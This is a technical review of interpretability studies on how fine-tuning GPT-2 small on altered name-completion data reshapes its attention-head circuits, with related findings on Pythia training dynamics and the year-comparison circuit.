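The Name Mover Heads changed most. In GPT-2 small, they give an average of 0.59 of their attention to the indirect object. Chhabra and colleagues report that after 3 epochs of training on random names, these heads had completely lost the ability to copy the indirect object, citing L9H9 as the example. Clean training for the same number of epochs had strengthened L9H9. The two datasets differ only in the last word, so the random answers must have caused the loss.

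The Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads also lost function. The backups' failure is surprising because McDougall and colleagues found that the Name Mover Heads' output keeps the backups from attending to the copied name, and that removing this output makes them attend to it more. If training had damaged only the Name Mover Heads, the backups should have started copying "Mary", which would have kept a large lead over "Elizabeth". So either training also changed the backups, or it changed something earlier in the model that affects every copying head.

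### Tracing the change back

Chhabra and colleagues favour the earlier change and locate it in the S-Inhibition Heads. After training on random names, these heads attended strongly to both names, not just the repeated one, and steered the Name Mover Heads away from both. Wang and colleagues had seen a milder version without retraining the model, when a prompt that repeated both names made the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second mention of each. In the corrupted model, these heads also attend to a name that occurs only once.

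The workshop version illustrates the change with L8H10, an unusual S-Inhibition Head. McDougall and colleagues found that L8H10 was the only head in layers 0 to 8 whose direct effect on the logits mattered much to GPT-2 small's loss on ordinary text. That effect also made the model less confident, as the negative heads' effects do. Training could therefore have changed L8H10 partly through its own effect on the logits, independently of the Name Mover Heads. The published version shows altered attention for the S-Inhibition Heads as a group, so the finding doesn't depend on L8H10 alone.

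In the workshop version, Chhabra and colleagues also examined the heads that feed into the S-Inhibition Heads. The Induction Heads and Previous Token Heads worked as before. But when the researchers used path patching to trace what reached the S-Inhibition Heads' queries, they found that the signal from the Induction, Previous Token and Duplicate Token Heads was too weak to steer the S-Inhibition Heads. They concluded that this was why those heads attended to both names.

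That conclusion doesn't follow, because the same signal is weak in the original model. Wang and colleagues found that earlier heads influence the S-Inhibition Heads mainly through their values and partly through their keys, with no significant direct effect through their queries. This is because an S-Inhibition Head computes its query at the final "to", whereas the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads write at the second "John". Their output can change the key and value that the S-Inhibition Head reads at that position, but it can affect the query only if another head moves it to the final "to".

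To explain the new attention to "Mary", Chhabra and colleagues would have needed to patch the keys as well, or to check whether the S-Inhibition Heads' own query and key weights had changed. The published version includes neither analysis. The finding that the earliest heads kept working is easier to accept, since the prompt still contains a repeated name and these heads are furthest from the loss.

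### Patching between the two models

Chhabra and colleagues also used cross-model patching to locate the damage. They patched attention patterns and head outputs into the original GPT-2 small, and in both cases the effects on logit difference were concentrated in heads of the known circuit. Of the MLP layers, only the first made a major contribution, and researchers usually treat that layer as an extension of the token embedding. They concluded that training had altered existing mechanisms in a few places and added no new ones.

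However, logit difference misses much of what the model learned. It compares only "Mary" with "John", but the biggest change in behaviour is in the probabilities of names that aren't in the sentence. On the tutorial's prompt, the original model gives about 10% of the probability to all tokens outside its top ten, so the other 98 names in the dataset get at most 10% in total. They would get 98% if the probability were spread evenly over all 100 names.

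Something in the model therefore learned to raise the logits of absent names after "gave milk to". A component that raised the logits of all 100 names by the same amount would leave the gap between "Mary" and "John" unchanged, so patching it would appear to do nothing. An MLP or a head outside the circuit could do this. The patching results are evidence of localised change only in the model's preference between the two names in the sentence. A better measure of lost copying would be the logit of "Mary" minus the average logit of the absent names, and patching with that measure could also reveal where the model learned to promote the absent names.

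### Why the negative heads weakened

The Negative Name Mover Heads weakened, although one would expect them to grow stronger, since they already lower the indirect object's logit and the gradient also pushes it down early in training.

A likely reason is that the negative heads had less to suppress once the Name Mover Heads stopped copying. McDougall and colleagues replaced the input that the negative heads receive from the Name Mover Heads with values from sentences containing three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended about equally to the indirect object and to the first mention of the subject. The difference in attention share was 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar effect on the output when they disabled the Name Mover Heads. The negative heads suppressed the right answer less, and L10H7 even promoted it slightly. Neither experiment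 changed the negative heads' weights.

The pressure to strengthen the negative heads would also have faded quickly. Once Mary's probability has fallen to 2%, the average push on her logit is −0.01, about a fiftieth of the initial push. The heads may have grown stronger in the first few hundred updates and then lost their input as copying collapsed. Measurements after 3 epochs can't rule this out.

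A negative head that attended equally to "Mary" and "John" could still suppress both names while contributing nothing to the logit difference. Chhabra and colleagues plotted L11H10's effect on each name separately and described its mechanism as degraded, so the weakening is probably more than an artefact of the metric. They could test whether L11H10's weights changed by feeding it the original Name Mover Heads' outputs in the corrupted model. If it suppressed "Mary" again, its weights would be largely intact.

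This explanation can't account for the Backup Name Mover Heads, which should have become more active when the Name Mover Heads failed.

### Whether the S-Inhibition Heads caused the failure

The Name Mover Heads and their backups may have failed together because the S-Inhibition Heads now steer every copying head away from both names. This would be a natural way for training to stop the copying, since the S-Inhibition Heads already control where the Name Mover Heads attend.

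For this to work, the S-Inhibition Heads must have gained a new effect as well as losing their old one. When Wang and colleagues removed the S-Inhibition Heads' information from the Name Mover Heads' queries in the original model, the Name Mover Heads shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". Ablating all four S-Inhibition Heads likewise left the circuit with almost no preference between the two names. Losing the S-Inhibition signal alone would therefore make the model copy both names, and both would stay well ahead of Elizabeth. Mary and Elizabeth can be nearly tied only if the model actively steers away from both Mary and John, or if the copying heads themselves are damaged.

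Damage to the copying heads is just as plausible, because the gradient on this data weakens copying both directly and through the S-Inhibition Heads. Both groups of heads should change during the same training run even if neither change depends on the other, so seeing both changes is only weak evidence that one caused the other.

Cross-model patching also can't show that restoring an S-Inhibition Head's old attention pattern would repair the corrupted model, because the Name Mover Heads there may have changed too. Copying the head's new pattern into GPT-2 small can show only that the pattern does harm in that model. The evidence so far shows just that the S-Inhibition Heads changed alongside the Name Mover Heads.

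Putting the original model's S-Inhibition outputs into the corrupted model would be a more direct test. If L9H9 started copying "Mary" again, the S-Inhibition Heads would be the main cause of the failure. Otherwise, L9H9's own weights would be the more likely cause. Wang and colleagues' copying test on the OV half alone would show whether L9H9 can still copy a name it attends to. Researchers could also repeat the training with the S-Inhibition Heads' weights frozen. If the Name Mover Heads stopped copying anyway, the failure didn't require a change in the S-Inhibition Heads.

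## The subject-duplication corruption, with the repeated name as the answer

In the subject-duplication data, the model has to complete "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with "Mark". Random answers made copying useless, but here the answer is in the sentence twice, so a model can keep copying and only has to copy "Mark" instead of "Rebecca". The answer is also fully predictable, so the loss on the final name can fall almost to zero, whereas with random names it can't average much below 4.6.

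In the workshop version, Chhabra and colleagues explain that they wanted an edit that changes the task but keeps the sentence grammatical. The sentences are still odd, because English would normally use "himself" instead of repeating the name.

When Wang and colleagues reversed the signals from GPT-2 small's four S-Inhibition Heads, the model favoured the repeated name about as strongly as it had favoured the other name. Training on the corrupted data could therefore have reversed those heads' output without changing the Name Mover Heads, but the Name Mover Heads changed most.

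### The size of the reversal

Chhabra and colleagues report that the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 over 5 epochs, or 3,180 updates. "Rebecca" is about 35 times as probable as "Mark" at the original average, while "Mark" is about 64,000 times as probable as "Rebecca" at the new one. The odds have shifted by a factor of about 2.2 million. They don't report how much individual sentences vary around these averages.

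The new preference is no stronger than the one clean training produces. After 3 epochs on clean data, the model favoured the right name by a logit difference of 11.56. But the corrupted model started out favouring the other name, so its logit difference had further to move. It moved by 14.61 in 5 epochs, more than the 13.21 that clean training added in 15. This fits the gradient calculation, in which the gradient on a name's logit is largest when the model gives the correct answer almost no probability.

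Logit difference is a better measure here than it was for random names, because the corrupted data trains the model to prefer one of the two names being compared. Logit difference still doesn't measure how much probability the model gives "Mark" overall, and Chhabra and colleagues report neither that probability nor the model's accuracy.

### What changed in the Name Mover Heads

Chhabra and colleagues plotted the output of L9H9 against its attention to each name. In the original GPT-2 small, this head raises the logit of "Rebecca". After training on the corrupted data, it raised the logit of "Mark" and lowered that of "Rebecca". According to the workshop version, the Name Mover Heads now attended to both mentions of the subject as well as to the indirect object.

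A change in attention alone would not produce this result. Suppose a head adds 3 to a name's logit when it gives that name all its attention. If it divides its attention equally among the two mentions of "Mark" and the one of "Rebecca", it adds 2 to "Mark" and 1 to "Rebecca". It favours "Mark", but it still raises "Rebecca". For L9H9 to lower "Rebecca", either its OV half must have changed or earlier layers must now write something different at the positions it reads. (Part of the drop may be harmless, because lowering every name's logit equally would leave the choice between them unchanged.)

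Because the model processes text from left to right, the residual stream at the first "Mark" and at "Rebecca" can't contain information about which name will be repeated. L9H9's OV half therefore can't distinguish the subject from the indirect object by reading those positions. To favour "Mark", the head must read from the second "Mark", or its query must carry a signal from there.

Reading from the second "Mark" would be an easy solution, because the repeated name in these templates is also the last name before the answer, so a model could learn to copy the most recent name without detecting any repetition. Chhabra and colleagues don't test for this shortcut, but a prompt with three different names would reveal it. Given "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Tim gave flowers to", a model that copies the most recent name would answer "Tim", while a model that relies on repetition should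 not favor Tim over the other two names.

### The S-Inhibition Heads lost their influence

Mean-ablating the S-Inhibition Heads had no significant effect in the corrupted model, whereas removing them from the original circuit had left almost no preference between the two names. Chhabra and colleagues write that these heads still bias the queries of the Name Mover Heads and Negative Name Mover Heads, but too weakly to matter. They say the mechanism is suppressed in these heads and in the others outside the two name-moving classes. The workshop version lists the Backup Name Mover Heads among those whose mechanism changed, while the published version omits them.

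We would expect this if the model now copies the most recent name, since it would no longer need to identify the repeated one. But ablation shows only that the model has stopped depending on the S-Inhibition Heads. These heads may have stopped writing their old signal, or they may still write it while the Name Mover Heads no longer respond to it. In the second case, the S-Inhibition Heads' weights could be almost intact, which might help explain why the model recovered when Chhabra and colleagues later retrained it on clean data.

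Cross-model patching can help distinguish these cases. If the S-Inhibition outputs from the corrupted model still steer GPT-2 small's Name Mover Heads away from "Mark", the signal is intact and the change is in the heads that receive it. Chhabra and colleagues patched every head's output in this way, but they discuss only L8H11's result individually.

Training may have weakened the S-Inhibition signal without reversing it because the loss became too small first. Early in training, weakening the signal lowers the loss by letting the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mark". Reversing it would lower the loss further, but the Name Mover Heads were changing at the same time. Once those changes made "Mark" nearly certain, little gradient remained to reverse the signal.

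### L8H11, a new copying head

Chhabra and colleagues describe L8H11, which is not one of the 26 heads in the original circuit, as a newly formed Name Mover Head that carries the subject's name to the end of the prompt. It is also the head for which pattern patching lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference and output patching raised it.

They conclude from these opposite signs that the head's overall contribution is negative. But the output patch measures both halves of the head together, so the head's overall effect in GPT-2 small was positive, the opposite of what one would expect from a head that copies "Mark".

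Both patches use the same new pattern, so the opposite results must come from the new OV weights or from changes in what the head reads. L8H11 comes just before the Name Mover Heads in layers 9 and 10 of GPT-2 small, which suggests how its output could favour "Rebecca". Two S-Inhibition Heads in the same layer, L8H6 and L8H10, write information about "Mark" that steers the original Name Mover Heads away from that name. If L8H11 now writes similar information, it would steer them further away. The Negative Name Mover Heads could add to the effect by suppressing "Mark" if L8H11 makes it a stronger prediction. In the corrupted model, where the later heads have changed, the same output could instead help to produce "Mark".

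Patching only the attention pattern leaves L8H11 with its old OV weights. The head then attends to new positions but might not write a signal that the Name Mover Heads can use, so its effect could easily have the opposite sign.

This explanation is an inference rather than a reported result, but path patching could test it. Researchers would send L8H11's new output only to the logits, then only to the queries of the Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues identified Name Mover Heads by their direct effect on the logits, so L8H11 counts as one only if its direct effect favours "Mark". If it acts mainly through the queries, it is closer to an S-Inhibition Head.

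### Whether a new mechanism appeared

L8H11 was outside the original circuit but contributes after the corrupted training. Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that new components arose, but argue that these repeat what other heads were already doing. GPT-2 small could already copy names, so their claim that corrupted training alters existing mechanisms without adding new ones is reasonable if a mechanism means a type of operation, but not if it means a particular set of components.

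The claim would also fail if the model has switched from excluding the repeated name to copying the most recent one, because that is a new procedure even if most of the heads involved are old. We can't determine whether the model has made this switch by listing the heads that changed.

The evidence for localised change has a further weakness. In the main text, Chhabra and colleagues say that the most affected heads match the circuit they found after 3 epochs of clean training. That circuit includes heads that clean training added, so it is easier to match than the original 26 heads. In an appendix, they make the stricter comparison with the original circuit and report that most, but not all, of the corruption lies there.

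They also found that the MLPs contributed very little to the corruption. But they patched the MLPs one layer at a time, and in GPT-2 small the MLPs matter far more together than individually, so this test could miss a change spread over several MLPs.

### Why the negative heads flipped

The Negative Name Mover Heads also reversed. L11H10 suppressed "Rebecca" in GPT-2 small but suppressed "Mark" after training, which Chhabra and colleagues call surprising. The workshop version describes the trained head as writing in the direction of "Rebecca". This has the same effect on the logit difference but would be a different behaviour, because a head can lower one name without raising the other. The published version, which says the head lowers "Mark", is easier to explain.

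The likely explanation is copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues found in these heads on ordinary text. It applies to any repeated word that earlier layers predict, not just to indirect objects. If training makes the Name Mover Heads predict "Mark", a copy-suppression head should suppress "Mark", even with its original weights.

McDougall and colleagues tested both halves of the process in the weights of L10H7, the other negative head. For the OV half, they calculated what the head would write if it attended to a single token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. For the QK half, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, as if the model were predicting that token, and compared it with keys for every token in the vocabulary. The predicted token's own key was the best match in 95.7% of cases. The match was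 much weaker when they built the query from the token's embedding instead, so the head responds to what the model is about to predict and isn't merely matching identical tokens.

A simplified formula shows how the flip can happen without any change in the head. Let *m_IO* and *m_S* be the logits that earlier layers have given the two names. Suppose the head attends only to these names, with attention scores β*m_IO* and β*m_S*, and lowers a name's logit by γ times its attention share. For simplicity, treat each name as appearing once. The softmax then makes the head's contribution to the logit difference

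−γ (*A_IO* − *A_S*) = −γ tanh(β(*m_IO* − *m_S*)/2)

With γ = 2 and β = 0.5, a lead of 3 contributes −1.27 if it is for "Rebecca" and +1.27 if it is for "Mark". The weights, represented by β and γ, are the same in both cases.

The flip is also unlikely to come from a change in the heads' own weights, because "Mark" is always the right answer in this data and the gradient works against suppressing it. If the heads still respond to their input in the same way, changes in the Name Mover Heads would alter that input and produce the suppression as a side effect.

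Copy suppression also predicts the results of the other two training runs. The negative heads grew stronger when clean training strengthened the Name Mover Heads, and they weakened when training on random answers stopped those heads from copying.

### Copy suppression or "twinning"

Chhabra and colleagues instead suggest that the Name Mover Heads and Negative Name Mover Heads are intertwined, with one doing the inverse of the other on certain tasks, which they call "twinning". They cite McDougall and colleagues' work when they discuss clean training, but they don't apply it to the flip.

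Twinning fits the data as a description, but it leaves open whether the two classes changed their weights together or one responded to the other. The order of the layers limits the possibilities. L11H10 comes after all three Name Mover Heads, so within a single run they can influence it but not the reverse. L10H7 likewise comes after L9H6 and L9H9, and it can't exchange information with L10H0 because they are in the same layer.

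The behaviour also occurs across different tasks. McDougall and colleagues tested repeated sequences of random tokens, where an ordinary induction head promotes the token that came next the first time. L10H7 suppressed that token, and it scored highest of all heads in GPT-2 small on this measure and on copy suppression in the name-completion task. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a reproducibility study of how models handle text that contradicts facts they have learned, similarly attributes the effect of heads that promote the factual answer to general copy suppression.

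The case for copy suppression has gaps. Most of the detailed evidence concerns L10H7, but Chhabra and colleagues plot the flip for L11H10. In a post accompanying their paper, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing say that L11H10 also suppresses copying, but to a lesser extent. They also found that the Name Mover Heads control the negative heads only partly through the direction that encodes the predicted name. Other information in the residual stream also affects the negative heads, and corrupted training could have changed it.

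### Swapping the weights

Exchanging the negative heads' weights between the two models would test whether the heads themselves changed. Researchers would copy the QK and OV weights of L10H7 and L11H10 from GPT-2 small into the corrupted model and run it on ordinary name-completion prompts. They would also do the reverse. Chhabra and colleagues report neither swap, so the outcomes below are predictions.

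| Swap | If only the heads' input changed | If the heads' own weights caused the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Original negative heads in the corrupted model | They suppress "Mark" | They suppress "Rebecca" or neither name |
| Corrupted negative heads in GPT-2 small | They suppress "Rebecca" | They suppress "Mark" |

Cross-model output patching can't replace this test, because the patched output was computed from the head's input in its original model. When the weights are swapped instead, the head computes its output from the input it receives in the new model.

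Researchers should measure each head's direct effect on each name's logit separately. The total logit difference could be misleading because the two negative heads compensate for each other. When L10H7 suppresses a name, L11H10 has less left to suppress, and McDougall and colleagues found that L11H10 partly took over after L10H7 was disabled. Researchers should therefore swap the heads separately and together.

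A mixed result, in which the original heads suppressed "Mark" only weakly in the corrupted model, would be harder to interpret. Training might have changed the heads' weights, or it might have changed how earlier layers encode a prediction, so that the original weights respond to it less strongly. Swapping the same heads between GPT-2 small and a model trained on clean data for 5 epochs would show how much a swap weakens the heads' effect when there is no reversal.

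The same test on L9H9 should give a different result, because a shift in its attention can't explain why it lowers the logit for "Rebecca". Restoring L9H9's original weights in the corrupted model should make it again raise the logit for whichever name it attends to. If it still lowered the logit for "Rebecca", the cause would lie in earlier layers rather than in L9H9, which Chhabra and colleagues use as their main example of corruption.

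## The duplication corruption, which left the heads unchanged

The first two corruptions changed the name at the end of the sentence. The duplication data keeps the correct name there but removes the repetition of the other name, so the second clause of the "Mark and Rebecca" sentence becomes "Tim gave flowers to Rebecca". Chhabra and colleagues intended this to inhibit the Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads, which detect that a name has occurred before. They trained GPT-2 small on the altered sentences for various numbers of epochs, found no statistically significant change in its mechanisms, and left explaining this to future work.

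They report this briefly in an appendix, with no table or figure, and don't say which measurements they compared or how small a change they could have detected. A small change could therefore have gone unnoticed. A change as large as those from the other two corruptions would have been hard to miss, since all three datasets were the same size and training used the same settings.

### Why this training had little to correct

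Chhabra and colleagues don't explain this result, but the circuit suggests a reason. With no repeated name to detect, a Duplicate Token Head should give the first "Mark" very little attention, and the gradient on an attention score is proportional to the share of attention that position receives. If the share is 0.001 instead of 0.5, the gradient there is about 500 times smaller, other things being equal. The head's weights can still drift, because its attention to other words has some effect on the loss.

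The later steps of the circuit remain useful because the answer is always a name from the first clause and never "Tim". If the S-Inhibition Heads still pass on the identity of the name they attend to, they will correctly steer the Name Mover Heads away from "Tim".

A study of a larger GPT-2 model supports this broader view of the later heads. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found all the components of the name-completion circuit in that model. They concluded that part of the circuit isn't specific to indirect objects and carries out a more general algorithm, copying from a list of options. A sentence about Mark, Rebecca and Tim still contains a list of names to copy from.

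This explanation works better for the detection heads than for the Name Mover Heads. On the corrupted data, the best a model can do is give "Mark" and "Rebecca" a probability of one half each, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that starts by giving each name 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, so training should strengthen copying, much as clean data did. Chhabra and colleagues report no such strengthening. GPT-2 small may already give these two names most of the probability, or the Name Mover Heads may have changed too little to reach significance. They don't report the loss before and after training, which would help to decide between these possibilities.

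The explanation also assumes that the two names in the first clause appear in both orders. If the indirect object always came second, as in the example sentence, the model could learn to copy the second name, which should change its heads.

### What GPT-2 small does with the second mention

The heads that this training left unchanged have a large effect on the model's output. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with outputs from sentences with a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as the same replacement in the S-Inhibition Heads. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The Duplicate Token and Induction Heads therefore mainly supply the position of the first mention.

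Wang and colleagues also fitted a formula to their experiments on the S-Inhibition Heads:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 *p* + 0.99 *t*

Here *p* is 1 when the position signal is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and *t* is 1, 0 or −1 when the identity signal is correct, unrelated or reversed. Reversing the position signal alone changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. If removing the repetition sets both *p* and *t* to zero, the formula predicts no preference between the two names. This is an extrapolation, because Wang and colleagues never set *p* to zero.

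### Replacing the second mention in Pythia

Dahiya and Blondin ran a close equivalent of that test in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), using Pythia, a family of open language models. For each model, Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints, or copies of the weights saved during training, so researchers can see when a mechanism develops. The main experiments used models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, all small by current standards.

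They gave the model a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives the drink. At the second "John" (S2), they replaced the residual stream with its value from a matching sentence in which Alice gives the drink. The matching sentence has the same form as the duplication data, but here it changes only the model's activations, not its weights. In the fully trained 160M model, the replacement lowered the average logit difference from +3.79 to −0.33. Substituting a random vector of the same length lowered it to −0.34. The damage therefore came from losing the original information at S2, and adding "Alice" made almost no difference.

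Removing the repetition from a prompt can thus eliminate the preference for the right name, even though training on sentences without the repetition had no detectable effect. The two results come from different models, but Dahiya and Blondin also studied two models with GPT-2 small's architecture that Stanford researchers had trained separately. They replaced the output of each model's first MLP with its output on a sentence without a repeated name. The logit difference fell by 4.08 in one model and 4.61 in the other, enough to make both favour the wrong name.

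### When the second mention does harm

Early in training, the same replacement helps. At step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia 160M preferred the right name on only 31.7% of prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Replacing the state at S2 raised the average logit difference from −0.75 to +0.20. Dahiya and Blondin repeated the random-vector replacement at other positions and found that only S2 changed from harmful to helpful:

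| Position replaced | Change in logit difference at step 2,000 | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second mention of the subject (S2) | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| First mention of the subject (S1) | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| Indirect object (IO) | −3.54 | −9.06 |
| Token after S1 | −0.82 | −4.45 |

The dip in accuracy also appeared in nine other 160M training runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights. Their average accuracy at the lowest point was 27.7%. The model's general ability to predict text improved throughout this period, as measured by its loss on ordinary text. At step 2,000, the most likely token was neither "John" nor "Mary" on 98.7% of prompts, and the two names had average probabilities of 2.4% and 1.2%.

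*Detection Without Suppression*, a 2026 workshop abstract on the same dip, gives evidence that the model already had information about whether a name had occurred before. A linear classifier could detect with 99% accuracy from the state at S2 whether the name was a repeat, while the model's accuracy on the task was 41%. But the classifier already reached about 89% on a model with random weights, so most of this accuracy doesn't depend on anything the model learned. To test whether a direction like the classifier's caused the errors, Dahiya and Blondin subtracted it from the state at S2. The model's accuracy fell further, from 31.7% to 23.0% at the strongest setting.

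They traced the errors instead to heads that copy the repeated name. To find these heads, they replaced the output of each of the 144 heads in Pythia 160M in turn and selected the 21 whose replacement helped the model favor the right name. On separate prompts, they then replaced all 21 heads' outputs at the final token with averages from sentences in which no name repeats. This control-mean replacement is a form of mean ablation. It avoids copying values from a single other sentence, which might improve the score simply by bringing in another name.

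The replacement raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. In another test on the 160M model, the chosen heads had an effect of 1.09, compared with 0.06 for the best of 200 sets of heads with similar attention and outputs. The gap was much smaller in a 160M model that Dahiya and Blondin trained themselves, where the chosen set had an effect of 0.319 and the best comparison set had an effect of 0.316.

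These results show that the heads favoured the wrong name, but not that they copied it. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the information that the heads read at the first mention of the subject with information from a different name. In the 160M model, this lowered the original name's logit by 2.03 and raised the new name's logit by 2.26, so the heads' output followed whichever name they read.

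### The late suppressor and the transplant

The head that contributes most to the preference for the right name at the end of training was almost inactive during the dip. In Pythia 160M, this head is L8H9. At step 2,000, it gave S2 less than 1% of its attention from the final token. That share rose to 85% by step 3,000 and 93% by the end of training. Over the same period, the head's direct effect on the repeated name's logit changed from almost zero to strongly negative. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced its output with an average in the finished model, the logit difference fell from 3.79 to 1.13, but the model still chose the right name on 78% of prompts.

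L8H9 shares features with two classes of head from GPT-2 small. It attends to S2, as an S-Inhibition Head does, and directly lowers a name's logit, as a Negative Name Mover Head does. The most important suppressing head was L10H10 in one Stanford model and L10H7 in the other, so suppression can depend on different heads in models with the same architecture.

To test whether the head's learned weights could correct the early errors, Dahiya and Blondin copied its query, key, value and output weights from the finished model into the same head at the early checkpoint. They left the rest of the early model unchanged, so the transplanted head computed its output from the early model's own internal values.

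| Model | Early logit difference | After the transplant | End of training | Share of the improvement recovered | Share from eight other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | 3.79 | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | 3.09 | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | 3.23 | 40.5% | 5.9% |

The last column shows that importing mature weights doesn't help in general, since there eight randomly chosen heads were transplanted together. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 in the 160M model raised the logit difference only to −0.54, so the early head wasn't doing the same thing as the mature head but too weakly. In the 410M model, adding the mature weights of eight heads that promote the right name raised the recovered share from 67.9% to 88.1%.

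The same kind of weight transplant could show whether GPT-2 small's negative heads changed during subject-duplication training. In Pythia, a head's weights still worked in a model from more than 100,000 steps earlier, so a transplant between two models only a few epochs of fine-tuning apart should be practical. Transplants could also strengthen the null result. If detection heads from the original GPT-2 small worked normally in the model trained on duplication data, and that model's heads worked normally in the original, their relevant weights would be largely intact.

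### What kind of data produces suppression

Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops before suppression. They suggest that suppression may become useful only once the model can promote the repeated name. This fits the gradient calculation, in which a wrong name with a probability near zero receives almost no gradient. They also suggest that the order could come from the training data.

To examine the role of data, they trained eight-layer models from scratch on Wikipedia text, replacing some of the text sequences with name-completion sentences. They tested the models on names that did not appear in those sentences.

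| Share of name-completion sequences | Accuracy during the dip | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | No recovery | 28.3% |
| 5% | 45.7% | 90.3% |
| 15% | 46.7% | 91.0% |
| 30% | No dip below chance | 75.7% |

All three models trained on name-completion sentences reached 100% on familiar names. The model trained on the most such sentences generalised least well to new names. In this setting, at least, sentences that reward avoiding the repeated name helped the model learn the rule. The duplication data contains no such sentences, but GPT-2 small already had its detection heads before the corrupted training began, and a mechanism may survive a few thousand updates without further reward. Training an early checkpoint on duplication data, before suppression has formed, would be a different test, because the missing repetition might prevent the suppressing head from developing.

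A component's effect also changed over training in OLMo-1B, another open model, where replacing the state at S2 raised the logit difference by 0.04 early in training and lowered it by 5.14 at the end. This change did not occur for subject–verb agreement in Pythia, where replacing the state at a distracting noun had a small positive effect throughout.

### When both names repeat

How to interpret the null result depends on what the detection heads are supposed to do. If the circuit removed every repeated name, as in the algorithm Wang and colleagues described, repeating "Mary" as well would leave the model with no reason to prefer either name.

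When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary", GPT-2 small's average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. At that average, "Mary" was still about 3.4 times as probable as "John". Repetition clearly matters, but the strict algorithm doesn't explain the remaining preference for "Mary".

Nainani and colleagues examined this case in more detail in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Their DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so each name appears twice. Their TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" appears three times and "John" twice. If the model suppressed the most frequent name, it should answer "John" to these prompts.

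The published circuit still favoured "Mary" on these prompts. Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits and found that, on the altered prompts, GPT-2 small uses all the same heads and some additional connections into them.

Part of the isolated circuit's success is an artefact of how researchers isolate it. The published circuit includes the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads only at the second mention of "John". To run the circuit alone, researchers mean-ablate everything else, including these heads at the later mentions of "Mary". The remaining heads therefore receive a repetition signal only for "John", an effect Nainani and colleagues call S2 Hacking. S2 Hacking can't explain why the full model also favours "Mary", because in the full model these heads remain active at every position.

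One possible explanation is that the S-Inhibition Heads steer away from the subject of the last clause, whether or not that name has appeared before. In ordinary name-completion prompts, the last subject is always the repeated name, so avoiding the last subject and avoiding the repeated name give the same result. The results differ when "Mary" repeats, because "John" is still the last subject. Avoiding the last subject can't be the whole rule either, since repeating "Mary" cut the logit difference by about two thirds. But "Mary" is also the subject of the added sentences, which may have drawn the S-Inhibition Heads' attention. Adding a sentence that repeats her name as an object, such as "The clerk greeted Mary", would separate the effect of repetition from that of being a subject.

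The duplication data barely contradicts this broader role, because "Tim" is the last subject and never the answer. Ending the same sentence with "Tim gave flowers to Tim" would contradict it without repeating any name in the prompt. If the S-Inhibition Heads changed more on that data than on the existing duplication data, their role would probably extend beyond repeated names. That edit also changes the final answer, so researchers would need to check that the difference wasn't just a side effect of changes in the Name Mover Heads.

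## Reversing a year-comparison task

In the name-completion experiments, corrupted training mainly changed attention heads, and the MLPs seemed to contribute little. Chhabra and colleagues also corrupted a task that depends heavily on the MLPs. Given "The war lasted from the year 1713 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with two digits that make the year later than 1713. The corrupted training set gives an earlier year instead, such as 1712.

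### How GPT-2 small compares years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, built the task from one template and 120 nouns, such as "war" and "pilgrimage". GPT-2 reads most years as two tokens, so "1713" becomes "17" and "13", and the model only has to predict the second token. If *s* is the last two digits of the start year and *p_y* is the probability of the two-digit answer *y*, the score is

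probability difference = Σ_{y>s} *p_y* − Σ_{y≤s} *p_y*

The score runs from −100% to 100%, and repeating the start year counts as a wrong answer. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%. A model that always answered "99" would score 100% without comparing anything, so Hanna and colleagues also subtracted the probability of the year just before the start year from that of the year just after it. The difference averaged 6 percentage points, which shows that the answers depend on the start year.

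Path patching revealed a circuit of seven attention heads and the MLPs in the last four layers (8 to 11). A fuller version adds three heads and four MLPs at the start of the model. The corrupted prompts were the original sentences with the last two digits of the start year changed to "01".

The seven heads attend from the end of the prompt to the digits "13" and write a vector that promotes "13" more than any other token. This brings the start year to the final position, where the MLPs can use it. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons. A neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number:

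MLP(*x*) = Σ_n *a_n*(*x*) · *w_n*

Hanna and colleagues interpreted these outputs with the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens it promotes. Direct logit attribution uses the same projection, but here it is applied to every possible year instead of two names. Each head promotes the start year itself, so the heads' outputs form a diagonal line when plotted with start years down the side and answers along the bottom. MLPs 9 and 10 promote all the later years, which form a triangle on the same plot. MLP 11 promotes roughly the first 50 years after the start year, and MLP 8 affects the answer mostly through the other three MLPs.

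No single neuron can make the comparison, because a neuron's activation only scales a fixed vector. But the combined contributions of the ten most important neurons in MLP 10 roughly reproduce the triangle.

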